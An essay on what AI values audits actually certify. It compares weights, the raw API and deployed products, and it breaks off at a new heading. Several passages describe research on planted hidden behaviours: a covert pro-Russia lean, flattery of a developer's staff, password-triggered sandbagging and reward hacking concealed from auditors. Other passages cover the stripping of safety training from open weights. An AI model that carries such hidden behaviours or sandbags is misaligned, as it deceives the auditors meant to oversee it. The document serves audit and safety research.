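# What counts as the model when auditors certify an AI's values

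## What a values audit claims, and what stands between the weights and the user

An AI audit examines an artificial intelligence system and ends in a stated conclusion about it. A values audit examines what the system tends to do and favour, including whether it answers honestly, treats people fairly and accepts correction from those responsible for it. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text using a vast set of learned numbers called weights. Most people reach the weights through an access path, which may be a company's app, the programming interface (API) it sells to other developers or, for some models, a downloaded copy of the weights. One public name can cover all of these paths, so an auditor has to identify the audit object, the exact thing the conclusion is about.

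Take an invented certificate: "Model M does not favour any political party." Developers already work towards claims of this kind. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, measures political bias and tries to prevent it. The sentence about Model M has four readings, one for each path an auditor might have used:

- The weights, running on the auditor's own machines with no instructions added, produce answers that favour no party.
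- The raw API, meaning the developer's interface without the instructions and tools of the consumer product, returns answers that favour no party.
- The same interface returns such answers with reasoning switched on, so that the model writes out intermediate steps before it replies.
- The finished product, with its instructions, tools and filters, gives such answers to the people who use it.

The certificate can be true of the weights but false of a product built on them, or the reverse. Suppose the weights lean slightly towards one party, but an instruction in the company's app gets the model to treat all parties alike. The certificate is then true of the app but false of the weights. Or suppose the weights are neutral, but a campaign group builds a chatbot on the raw API and instructs it to promote the group's candidates. The certificate is still true of the weights, but everyone who uses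 that chatbot gets partisan answers from Model M.

### From the screen to the weights and back

A user of Model M's app types "Which party should I vote for?" Real services use all of the layers below to handle the question, though companies arrange them in different orders and merge some of them.

The text first enters the product client, the app or web page on the user's device, where material can already be added to the question. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian page that reproduces the English instructions for the Claude apps, mentions a memory built from past chats and stored preferences about tone and format. Two people who type the same question may therefore send different text. Users choose which of the settings offered by the company are on.

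The system prompt comes next. It is a block of instructions that precedes the user's first message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps open every conversation with one, and the company revises it periodically, but the revisions do not apply to the API. The wording matters a good deal for questions about political parties. In the version for Claude Opus 5 dated 30 October 2026, Anthropic told the model to treat every side "the same way", with the same effort and tone. Ten days later, without changing the model's name, the company added rules for people who want help deciding how to vote: Claude may name a candidate or a position that fits the user's views, but not a party. An earlier prompt for a different model, in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), has a section on even-handedness but no paragraph on parties.

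The company behind the app writes this layer, and a firm that builds its own product on the API writes its own version. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions can come from OpenAI, developers and users, and that each instruction has an authority level that determines which one prevails when they conflict.

If web search is on, the question also involves a harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns. The harness runs the searches the model requests, adds the results to the conversation and calls the model again, so the answer about parties depends partly on which web pages the search returns. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats a test of an "agent" as a test of the harness and the model working together. Whoever builds the product controls the harness, though the user can often turn search off.

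A router then picks which model will answer, or how long it will reason. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, a help page for organisations that buy ChatGPT, lists choices from "Instant" upwards and says that the model behind "Instant" can change as newer ones arrive. The customer's administrators may be able to control automatic routing to reasoning, so an employer can also influence which model answers an employee's question or how long it reasons.

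Before the weights process the question, an input filter may check it. This is usually a classifier, a separate program that decides which requests to let through. The categories in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* include cyberattacks, dangerous biology and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. No named category concerns party politics, although a catch-all covers other parts of the usage policy, so a question about voting should normally pass. However, an earlier question can affect which model answers it. When a classifier blocks a request to one of the Claude Fable models, another Claude model may answer instead, and later turns of the conversation can go straight to the substitute. Someone who asks about computer security and then, ten minutes later, about parties may get the political answer from a different set of weights. Anthropic switches models this way by default in its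 apps, while API customers have to set it up themselves. In both the apps and the API, Anthropic sets the filters and labels each response with the model that produced it.

A snapshot is one fixed version of the weights. Only the developer can replace it, but the name that callers use may be an alias, a public name that the developer can point to different snapshots over time. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* gives the default snapshot the same undated name as the model, so a caller cannot tell from the name alone whether two calls a month apart used the same weights. Separate names can also refer to the same model. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as one underlying model with different safeguards.

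The weights turn the text so far into probabilities for the next fragment. Software samples a fragment from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. With reasoning on, the model first writes out its reasoning, which becomes part of the input for its answer. Callers of GPT-6 Astra choose an effort level from "low" to "max", and ChatGPT users set it through the model picker.

An output filter can check the reply as the model generates it. Anthropic's classifiers can stop a reply partway through. If the caller has set up a fallback and is streaming the reply, a second model then continues from the text the first had already produced, so a single answer can come from two sets of weights.

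The served system is everything that produces an answer at a given moment (weights, prompts, safeguards, settings, harness and routing), though laws and official codes distinguish models from systems in their own ways. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, sort the components by whether the model provider, the application developer or the user controls them. Each party typically sees only the part it manages. Neumann and Singh argue that auditors mostly test the model in isolation or the application as a black box, and so overlook how the components in between affect one another.

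### What a model tends to do, and what it can do

All these layers would trouble an auditor less if values behaved like capabilities. A capability is something a model can do, such as translating Finnish or finding a flaw in a program. The values in a values audit are what it tends to do, and researchers often call them propensities. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, define these as systematic tendencies in behaviour, biases and value alignment among them, and give the difference a mathematical form. In the standard model of capability testing, the chance of success on a task is

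$$P = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the task and $a$ the steepness of the curve. More ability always helps. For a propensity they multiply two such curves:

$$P = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the lower and upper limits of what the task tolerates, and $A$ is a scaling factor. Success is likely only when $\theta$ is between the limits. In their example, a system that prefers red has to pick the fuller of two pots. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even the slightest preference for red makes it pick the wrong pot. If the blue pot holds $200, it can have a much stronger preference and still pick the right one. A test of party neutrality is like the $101 case, except that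 both limits are tight, because a lean towards any party counts as a failure.

Certification is difficult because $\theta$ can change with the set-up even when the weights stay the same. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) deliberately uses system prompts to shift a model along a scale from −3 to +3.

A capability test is meant to find the most a model can do under any set-up, so one strong result is informative. If a model breaks a cipher once, with one prompt and one harness, it can break that cipher, even if it fails a hundred times with worse tools. A values claim such as "favours no party" covers many set-ups, and finding no bias in one does not rule it out in the others. A tester who is free to choose the set-up can sometimes determine the result.

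Two scores that Anthropic uses for agents quantify the gap. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. With three attempts and a 75% success rate per attempt, pass@k is about 98% and pass^k is about 42%. A values claim is closer to pass^k. If Model M gives an even-handed answer 99 times in 100, and its lapses are independent, it has only about a 37% chance of answering a hundred questions without a lapse.

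The contrast depends on how someone words the claim. "Model M cannot design a pathogen" is about a capability, but it also covers every set-up, and a tester who fails to get a design may just have used a weak harness. "Someone can get Model M to praise a party" is about behaviour, but one transcript is enough to prove it. A certificate of good values will usually have to cover every set-up, because its readers want to know what the model will do when nobody is checking.

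The audit's claim can't cover every set-up either. A chatbot told to play a party's press officer will probably favour that party, and few people would hold that against Model M. Somebody has to decide which set-ups count. *PropensityBench* (2025) makes the condition part of what it measures, which is what models would do "if empowered with dangerous tools". For Model M, the relevant condition might be ordinary questions from voters, with no instruction to take sides.

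### The full form of the claim

An audit claim has five parts: the object, its configuration, the time of testing, the property it showed, and the tests used. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, calls an audit result "a dated claim about a provider-controlled object", because an auditor can measure only what one identifier returns on one date. Such a claim can go out of date in two ways. In what Facchini calls version drift, the provider keeps the model but changes the configuration around it, for instance with new safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces or withdraws the object itself, the model behind the name.

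*Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026) gives a nearly complete statement of this kind, although here a language model is the auditor and medical decision networks are being audited. The researchers describe their auditor as Claude Opus 5.5, run through version 2.1.299 of the Claude Code harness at the "high" effort setting. They accessed it through an account login, using a model alias rather than a dated version, and could not control the sampling settings, which govern how the software draws from the model's probabilities. They conclude that their results describe the model "as it was served on that day".

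On that pattern, Model M's certificate might run as follows:

> In a test on 3 and 4 November 2026, the endpoint behind the alias "model-m" was equally willing to answer questions about each of the five largest parties in country X. The test used 1,200 questions in matched sets that differed only in the party named, sent through the developer's API with no system prompt, no tools and medium reasoning effort.

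This is a much narrower claim than "does not favour any political party". Testing with no system prompt leaves out the app, and testing at "medium" leaves out every other reasoning setting. Equal willingness to answer is also only one thing that not favouring a party could mean, since a model might answer just as readily about each party and still pick kinder facts for one of them. Extending the result to December would require a chain of custody, which is a checkable link from the version the auditor tested to the version now answering users.

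### What the auditor gets and what the auditor certifies

The access path determines what an auditor can examine, but the auditor chooses separately what to certify. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) treats access as a series of levels reaching further into a model's internal workings, which future work could extend to weights and training data. For values, a higher level does not support every certificate that a lower one does. A person with an ordinary app account can observe how the company's whole system handles a question about parties, which a person with only the weights cannot do.

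An auditor who holds the weights knows which snapshot is being tested and can run it as often as the budget allows. To certify the app, the auditor also needs the system prompts, filters, harness and routing rules, which public documents may not include. Even someone with a copy of Claude's weights could not rebuild the Claude app from public documents, because Anthropic does not publish the prompts for chats with web search on.

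An auditor with access only to the product sees replies that have already passed through the other layers. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Release* that an interface can hide layers such as content filters, which skew a user's impression of the model. If the product's answers about political parties are balanced, the auditor cannot tell from outside whether the balance comes from the weights or from instructions that the company could delete at any time.

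Sometimes an auditor can't confirm which weights are behind a service. *Betting against the simulator* (2026) considers an API that returns replies without showing which model wrote them. The provider could advertise one model and answer some queries with a smaller one, or with the same weights stored at lower numerical precision. The remedy is to send each prompt to both the API and a local copy of the advertised model, and compare the replies. That works for models with downloadable weights, but an outsider auditing a closed model has no local copy and must trust the provider about which model is answering. Even a perfect match would only establish which weights had answered, and auditors would still need separate tests for whether those weights favour a party.

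An auditor can avoid the mismatch by certifying a single layer. *AISPA* (2026) describes a procedure for auditing system prompts on their own. A reviewer divides the prompt into short spans, sets aside those that define the product's basic function and scores the rest. For example, an instruction never to admit to being an AI counts against transparency. A reviewer could similarly check Model M's system prompt for instructions that favour a party, without querying the model. The certificate would then cover the instructions but not how closely Model M follows them.

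## The weights as the thing certified

An auditor can treat the weights as one layer to certify alone, as *AISPA* treats the system prompt. Model M's certificate would then cover a set of files, wherever anyone runs them. Many people mean these files when they say "the model", and there is a serious argument for certifying values this way. But the auditor first has to be able to identify the files.

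### When two copies are the same weights

Hashes can be used to check whether two sets of weights are identical. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string (64 characters for the widely used SHA-256), and changing a single weight changes the string. If the hash in the certificate matches the hash of a downloaded file, the weights are the same for all practical purposes. A large model comes in many files, so the certificate needs either a hash for each file or one hash of the full list of file hashes.

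Comparing hashes can show that two models are the same but not that they differ, because copying the same numbers into a different file format changes the hash without changing the model. An auditor who finds a mismatch needs to look further, since the cause may be anything from harmless repackaging to a model with different values.

Take quantisation, which means storing the numbers less precisely to save memory. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the larger open models of 2024, needed at least 810 GB at 16 bits per number and 405 GB at 8 bits, by the estimate of Solaiman and colleagues. Most people who run the smaller copy would say they're running the same model. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, show why an auditor shouldn't assume so. Training software accumulates its changes in 32-bit numbers, whereas developers usually release weights in a 16-bit format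 called bf16. Rounding to bf16 wipes out any change $\Delta w$ to a weight $w_0$ that is too small:

$$|\Delta w| < 2^{\lfloor \log_2 |w_0| \rfloor - 8}$$

For a weight of 0.0123 the limit is about 0.00003. In general it is between 0.2% and 0.4% of the weight.

Proud and Fram trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to get worse at the programming language Perl. Early in two such runs, they compared the 32-bit weights with the saved copies, which were rounded to bf16, a 16-bit format. The drop in the likelihood of correct Perl code was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the copies, so more than half of the effect was missing from the files a developer would publish. The arithmetic used to run the model also changed, so rounding may not explain all of the gap. The experiment tested only programming, but rounding affects numbers in the same way whatever they encode. If a developer gently trains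 a partisan lean out of Model M and an auditor tests the 32-bit version, the lean could come back in the release. The auditor therefore has to test and hash the weights at the precision people will run.

A small fine-tune, meaning further training on a few examples, is a harder case because so little changes. Proud and Fram trained six versions of Qwen3-8B to refuse questions about invented film directors, then trained them again to answer. Eight steps of training, the smallest attack they measured, cut refusals to 20% or less in all six. Refusing is something a model tends to do, so this result is closer to what a values audit tests than the Perl result is. It suggests that a brief edit to the weights can change behaviour a lot.

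An adapter doesn't even touch the original files. It is a small extra set of weights that software adds to the originals when the model runs. In the common method, LoRA, a matrix of weights $W$ becomes

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices whose product has the same shape as $W$. If $W$ is 8,192 by 8,192, it holds 67 million numbers, and an adapter of rank 64 (the width of the thin matrices) needs only about one million. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used rank-64 adapters to plant hidden behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. If the adapter stays in its own file, every hash of the original weights still matches. A certificate for the weights therefore has to add that nobody has loaded an adapter.

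Finally, a developer may train a helpful-only version from the same base model, without the usual training to refuse. The two versions have different hashes, so they are easy to tell apart. Testing one can reasonably support conclusions about the other's capabilities, since a model that doesn't refuse gives testers a clearer view of what both versions can do. It is much weaker evidence about the other's values, because the versions differ in part of the training that shapes what a model tends to do.

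The safest rule is to treat any changed weights as a new audit object until somebody has tested whether the old result still holds. Repeated testing is expensive, but if every model derived from certified weights inherited the certificate, a certificate for Llama 3.3 70B would also cover the version with Russian sympathies.

### The argument from dispositions

The case for certifying weights runs as follows:

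1. Values are lasting dispositions.
2. Only the weights are common to every deployment of a model.
3. So the weights are what an auditor should certify.

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. Sugar is disposed to dissolve in water even while it is dry. Weights have dispositions in this sense because they don't change between calls, so the same text and settings give the same probabilities for the next token, apart from small numerical differences between machines.

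The conditions can be very narrow, though. One of the behaviours Sheshadri and colleagues planted is to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behave normally with everyone else. That is a lasting disposition, but an auditor who never claims to work at Anthropic will miss it. A disposition also lasts only until somebody trains the weights further, and eight training steps were enough to end the refusals in Qwen3-8B. The first premise is therefore true of a particular file, but doubtful for a model in the looser sense of something that keeps its name through updates and copies.

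The second premise is too strong. A single answer from a Claude model can come from two sets of weights, and people run compressed copies of open models, whose weights differ from the originals. A weaker version seems right: the weights usually vary less from one product to the next than system prompts, filters and tools do. But being common to all the products doesn't make the weights decisive in any of them. Agarwal (2026), who audited the open model Kimi K3 for Anzen Research, compared two ways of running it. In one, the developer hosted the model, with reasoning on and a filter active. In the other, a different company hosted the official weights in a 4-bit format, with reasoning off and no such filter. The results shifted so much that Agarwal considers any single summary too unstable for policy. Several things changed at once, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each one mattered.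 But it is a reason not to treat a result from one set-up as a fact about Kimi K3 in general.

The step to the conclusion is the weakest part. Weights on their own produce no answers. They determine a probability for each possible reply $y$, given a prompt $x$ and settings $s$:

$$p(y \mid x, s; \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights. Until someone supplies $x$ and $s$, there is no behaviour to call honest or partisan. One set of weights can also play many characters. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to act as a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and gave them a system prompt with that name during the audits. One of their tools has the same weights write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. With the model that flatters Anthropic's researchers, this tool produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The certificate would presumably be about the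 assistant's values, but the weights don't pick out the assistant without the prompt and the chat format.

Defenders of the argument can reply that dispositions always need conditions. Nobody thinks sugar's solubility belongs to the water. An auditor can put many prompts to the weights, under many settings, and certify the pattern of answers. Proud and Fram give a worst-case version of such a claim for a capability that a developer has tried to remove:

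$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}(B),\; f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathcal{M}_f\big(\text{cast}(a(\theta))\big) \le \tau$$

The score $\mathcal{M}_f$ must never exceed the threshold $\tau$, whatever change $a$ an attacker makes to the weights $\theta$ within a budget $B$, and whichever format $f$ on a list $\mathcal{F}$ the auditor uses to ask the questions. Before asking, the auditor rounds the changed weights to the precision people will run. For Model M, the score could be the share of answers that favour a party. With no attacks allowed, the formula becomes a claim about the file as published.

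This reply lets auditors keep certifying the weights, but it makes the list $\mathcal{F}$ part of the certificate, and it's easy to leave something off that list. Proud and Fram ran into this problem when they edited Qwen models to suppress geography facts. In eight runs that edited a deep layer, accuracy fell to between 47% and 60% when they ranked possible answers by how likely the model was to write them. When they instead asked the same models a yes-or-no question about each answer and ranked the answers by the probability of "yes", the true answer came first every time. An auditor who used only the first format would have greatly underestimated what the weights still held.

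### What an auditor can do with the weights

Holding the weights should help an auditor find the conditions that a list of prompts leaves out. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) is an early statement of this view. An auditor with black-box access can send inputs and study the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the model's intermediate computations, and the ability to fine-tune. Grey-box access covers many levels in between, such as an interface that also returns token probabilities. The paper also defines "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results.

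Their main objection to black-box audits is that there are far too many possible inputs to try. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses miss backdoors (behaviours that only a hidden trigger sets off) and other rare failures. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw. For a values audit, the most worrying example is a system that passes simple statistical tests for discrimination but still has undesirable biases in its reasoning.

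With the weights, an auditor can read the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between the input and the answer. The auditor can use a simple classifier called a probe to look for signs of deception in the activations, or alter them to push the model towards, say, honesty. The auditor can also compute gradients, which measure how much an output would change if any part of the input or any weight changed slightly. The auditor can use these to search for a prompt that gets Model M to praise a party, rather than guessing. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities or behaviours that ordinary prompts don't.

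Casper and colleagues describe "de facto" white-box access, which lets auditors run any process on the weights without the developer handing over a copy. They also want auditors to disclose what access they had, since readers need to know this to interpret a result. As far as the public knew in early 2024, outside auditors of the leading closed models had worked with black-box access and limited documentation.

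### Do auditors with the weights find more?

Researchers have since tested this with auditing games, in which one group plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues planted an objective of reward hacking, which means scoring well with the system that grades the model in training without doing what its designers wanted, and then trained the model to conceal it. Four teams investigated without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Two of the methods in that work didn't require access to the model's internals. One gets the model to write the user's next message, and the other removes the chat format and lets the model continue raw text. Either can reveal things the model hides when it answers as the assistant.

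An auditor also has to avoid flagging normal models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a project of the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, included some normal models that looked suspicious. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. The red team trained two models to do worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. Three others performed normally, but the red team could give any model odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. In the first 160 person-hours, the auditors could use prompts and probes but could not train the models. They classified one model out of five correctly, missing one sandbagger and flagging all three normal models. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two out of five correctly, which was still worse than chance.

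Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, which prompts could not do. Models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training for removing sandbagging, which is easier than detecting it.

The method is hard to apply to values. One worked example can't teach a model much chemistry, so a large jump in its chemistry score suggests that it already had the knowledge. But a few examples of partisan answers might well teach a model to be partisan. If Model M starts to praise a party after fine-tuning, the auditor won't know whether the training revealed an existing partisan lean or created one.

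*AuditBench*, from February 2026, is the most direct comparison of audits with different types of access. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, by combining two methods of planting with two ways of training the model not to confess. The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target and set its system prompt, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour.

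| Extra tool | Reads or alters activations? | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |
| Forcing the first words of the reply | No | 51.6% |
| Getting the model to write the user's message | No | 53.2% |
| Letting the model continue raw text | No | 58.0% |

For the last three tools, a second model wrote a varied set of prompts. Without those prompts, the same techniques did no better than plain chat. On the easiest group of models, the tools that used activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they did slightly worse than chat alone.

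This seems to weaken the case made by Casper and colleagues, though the result is partly explained by the agent's frequent failure to use good evidence. In one case, a tool found features related to the format of programming-contest problems, close to the planted habit of faking solutions to pass tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. A more capable auditor might do better with the same tools. *AuditBench* also didn't test fine-tuning, the most useful technique in the sandbagging game. And the most effective tools are "black-box" only in the sense that they don't use activations. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the chat format or write the first words of a reply, but a consumer app doesn't let its users do either. On this evidence, controlling exactly what text reaches the weights helps an auditor more than examining activations.

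Even the best tool missed a lot. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden lean, and that an audit catches 58% of those and never flags a model without one. A clean result then lowers the chance of a hidden lean from 10% to about 4.5%. For the models hardest to audit, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and at that rate a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8%.

### Weights that anyone can change

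A certificate tied to a hash of the weights works best for open-weight models. Anyone who downloads the files can check them against the hash, and anyone who runs them on their own machines knows that the version won't change. Users of a closed model can't make that check, though special hardware might one day let them verify which weights are running.

But the same person can also alter the files. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can easily switch off any filter that comes with the weights, and that a developer can't recall copies. In April 2025, OpenAI reverted an update of GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has had over three million downloads a month. Removing safety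 training has become routine. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs counts 3,471 models with their safety training removed that were published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. Other people repackaged each of them in compressed formats an average of 2.4 times.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for worst-case assessments of open-weight models to include malicious fine-tuning. That makes sense for dangerous capabilities, but a values audit that did the same would fail every model, because enough fine-tuning can make any of them partisan. An auditor could instead report how much fine-tuning that takes, such as the number of training steps before Model M starts to favour a party. This would correspond to the budget $B$ in Proud and Fram's formula. The certificate would cover only the published files, and anyone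 who modified them would need a new certificate.

Developers can try to make this harder by building a safeguard into the weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did so with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. According to the Kimi launch announcement, the model is a version of Kimi K3 with much more training. Moonshot had noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as this additional training increased. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scored attempts. It removed both before the open release and kept the general coding tasks. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company did not want an open release to push hacking ability beyond that of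 the best existing models.

Moonshot then compared the result with a version trained without the cuts, on an internal test of exploiting real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports scores of 90.5% without the cuts, 81% for the released model and 33.3% for the older K3. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, and put it below DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%. The released model was still far better at hacking than K3. Unlike a filter, this safeguard is part of the weights, so an auditor can test for it in any exact copy. But someone with the weights can train the missing material back in, and Moonshot's test doesn't measure how hard that would be.

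Filtering training data looks less promising for values. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues find that filtering out the data of a whole scientific or engineering field can build lasting safeguards into a model, but that filtering for simpler propensities, such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests, does not. Even if a developer kept every campaign leaflet out of Model M's training data, a party activist with the weights and a few leaflets might need only an afternoon to undo the effect.

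## The raw API as the thing certified

Outsiders can't download the weights of a closed model, so an independent auditor usually calls its raw API. A call contains a message, an optional system prompt and some settings, and the API returns the model's reply. Most published tests use the raw API, as *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) points out.

One reason to test the raw API is price. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) made 36,918 calls to hosted open models for $7.20, or about a fiftieth of a cent each. At that rate, the 1,200 questions behind Model M's certificate would cost 23 cents, although Parikh asked for one-word answers, and a full reply from a leading model costs far more. Another reason is that auditors can cover many models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compares 192, listed by their names on OpenRouter, a reseller that forwards each call to one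 of many hosts.

Testers also don't need the developer's permission. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) argues that fixed questions and simple scoring rules make outside measurement cheap enough to become routine, "with no lab scoring itself". An API caller can choose the system prompt and send the same request a thousand times, which is awkward or impossible in an app.

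### What "raw" leaves in

The message still passes through several layers before it reaches the weights, starting with formatting. Chat models are trained on text with special markers at the start and end of each speaker's turn, and the API uses a chat template to add those markers to the caller's message. Hosts don't always use the official template. *AgentProv* (2026) examined 75 endpoints for open models, comparing the number of tokens (the fragments in which a model reads text) that each reported with the number the official template would produce. Parikh reports that 44% of the endpoints departed from the template. Nine consistently reported the same number of extra tokens, a sign of a hidden prompt.

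Results can also depend on the settings the caller leaves blank. *Before You Continue* (2026), a safety test of 13 models through OpenRouter, kept each provider's defaults for reasoning effort and for temperature, which controls how random the replies are. Many developers do the same, so the test is realistic, but the models may not have answered under the same conditions. Defaults can vary even for a single model. When Parikh called DeepSeek V4 Flash at 15 endpoints, it reasoned on at least 99% of calls at 11 of them, on none at three, and on 38% at the last.

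The tester's own software can also add instructions. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) includes a condition meant to have an empty system prompt, but the client program still added a directive telling one model not to reason. The researchers noticed this and named the condition "no safety prompt" instead.

Providers can also add instructions that the caller never sees. Parikh asked a range of models for today's date, with no system prompt. The question was billed as 12 input tokens on GPT-4o and 1,247 on Grok 4.7, and Grok's surplus was the same for every other message. The surplus is enough for roughly 900 words of English, which could include rules about political parties. Added text doesn't always appear in the bill. GPT-5.5 gave the correct date even though the bill covered only the question. All of these calls went through OpenRouter, a reseller,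 so the extra text could have come from OpenRouter or from the developer.

Filters matter most for a values audit. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) tested 14 models with harmful requests and scored their refusals from 0 to 1. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 1.00, but API moderation had blocked every request before the model ran, so the scores contain no information about either model's weights. In the benchmark's political persuasion category, the other twelve models scored between 0.02 and 0.89. An auditor who credited Claude Opus 4.8 with refusing to write propaganda would be relying on requests the model never processed.

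### Names, dates and hosts

A developer can point an alias to different weights at any time, so an auditor should call a dated snapshot where one exists, though often none does. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental-health advice that 41 models give, used the developers' APIs and found dated snapshots for only five. For the rest, it recorded whatever model name the API returned with each reply.

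Even a snapshot is open to what Facchini calls version drift. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, note that one name can lead to different configurations depending on the time, region, account type or host. They collected 69,600 observations of a code that OpenAI's API returns to identify the configuration behind a reply. Over two months and six model names, no endpoint, including the dated snapshots, was stable enough for an auditor to rely on the code. A new code needn't mean different answers, let alone different politics, but it does mean that testing the same snapshot doesn't guarantee testing the same served system.

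The auditor also has to name the host. A developer may run its own endpoint, let a cloud company such as Microsoft offer the model, or sell access through a reseller. Anyone with the hardware can host an open model. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reached Anthropic's and OpenAI's models directly, two Gemini models through Google's cloud, and the other Gemini models and several open ones through OpenRouter. Some of the differences it found between models could therefore be differences between hosts. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) explains that a claim may concern a model family, a version, an endpoint or the routing of a single request, and that evidence for a claim about one of these doesn't prove claims about the others.

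### One alias, two routes

The route a request takes to a model can affect the answer. In June 2026 a researcher sent each of 100 harmful requests to the alias gemini-3.1-pro-preview through OpenRouter and directly to Google at the same time, with identical text and settings. Eleven AI models from different developers then graded the replies. The median grader rated 57% of the OpenRouter answers harmful, compared with 12% of those direct from Google. All eleven graders rated more of the OpenRouter answers harmful.

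The researcher also used a stricter measure, which counted a reply only if the model had written an explicit tag accepting the request.

| Date | Route | By tag | By graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June | OpenRouter | 57% | 57% |
| 11 June | Google directly | 6% | 12% |
| 14 June | OpenRouter | 57% | not graded |
| 14 June | Google directly | 3% | not graded |
| 23 June | OpenRouter, host labelled "Vertex" | 27% | not graded |
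| 23 June | OpenRouter, host labelled "AI Studio" | 2% | not graded |

The two measures give different figures for Google because the replies came in different forms. On 11 June every reply through OpenRouter had a tag, but 84 of the 100 from Google had none, and most of those were ordinary prose. A program that looks for tags misses a harmful answer written as prose. The graders read the whole text, so 12% is the better figure, and the gap is closer to fivefold than tenfold.

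The tag rate varied even under a single dated version string. OpenRouter reported serving a snapshot from 19 February 2026, and under that string the rate was 57%, 57%, 35%, 39% and 19% over twelve days. Both hosts tested on 23 June also returned the same string, but their rates were 27% and 2%.

One possible explanation is that OpenRouter was dividing its calls between the two hosts in changing proportions. If a share $q$ of the calls goes to a host with rate $p_1$ and the rest to a host with rate $p_2$, the overall rate is

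$$p = q\,p_1 + (1-q)\,p_2 \le \max(p_1, p_2)$$

At the 23 June rates, sending about two-thirds of calls to "Vertex" would give 19%, and no mixture of 27% and 2% can reach 57%. Unless a third host was involved, at least one of the two must have behaved differently earlier in the month. It is unclear whether it complied more often then or only tagged its replies more often, because the graders never scored the later runs.

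The researcher ruled out some causes. When both halves of each pair went through OpenRouter, the gap disappeared, so the test software wasn't creating it. Turning off Google's optional content filters made almost no difference. The remaining possible causes are different weights, a hidden instruction or some other difference in configuration, and nobody outside the companies can tell which.

This is also one person's test of one alias, with a set-up built to draw out compliance, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. Individual decisions were noisy. Between the first two OpenRouter runs, 36 of the 100 changed, although the total stayed at 57. OpenRouter supplied both the host labels and the assurance that it passed the requests on unaltered. The size of the gap on 11 and 14 June is hard to explain by chance, but the experiment shows only that a gap this large can occur.

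### How typical the gap is

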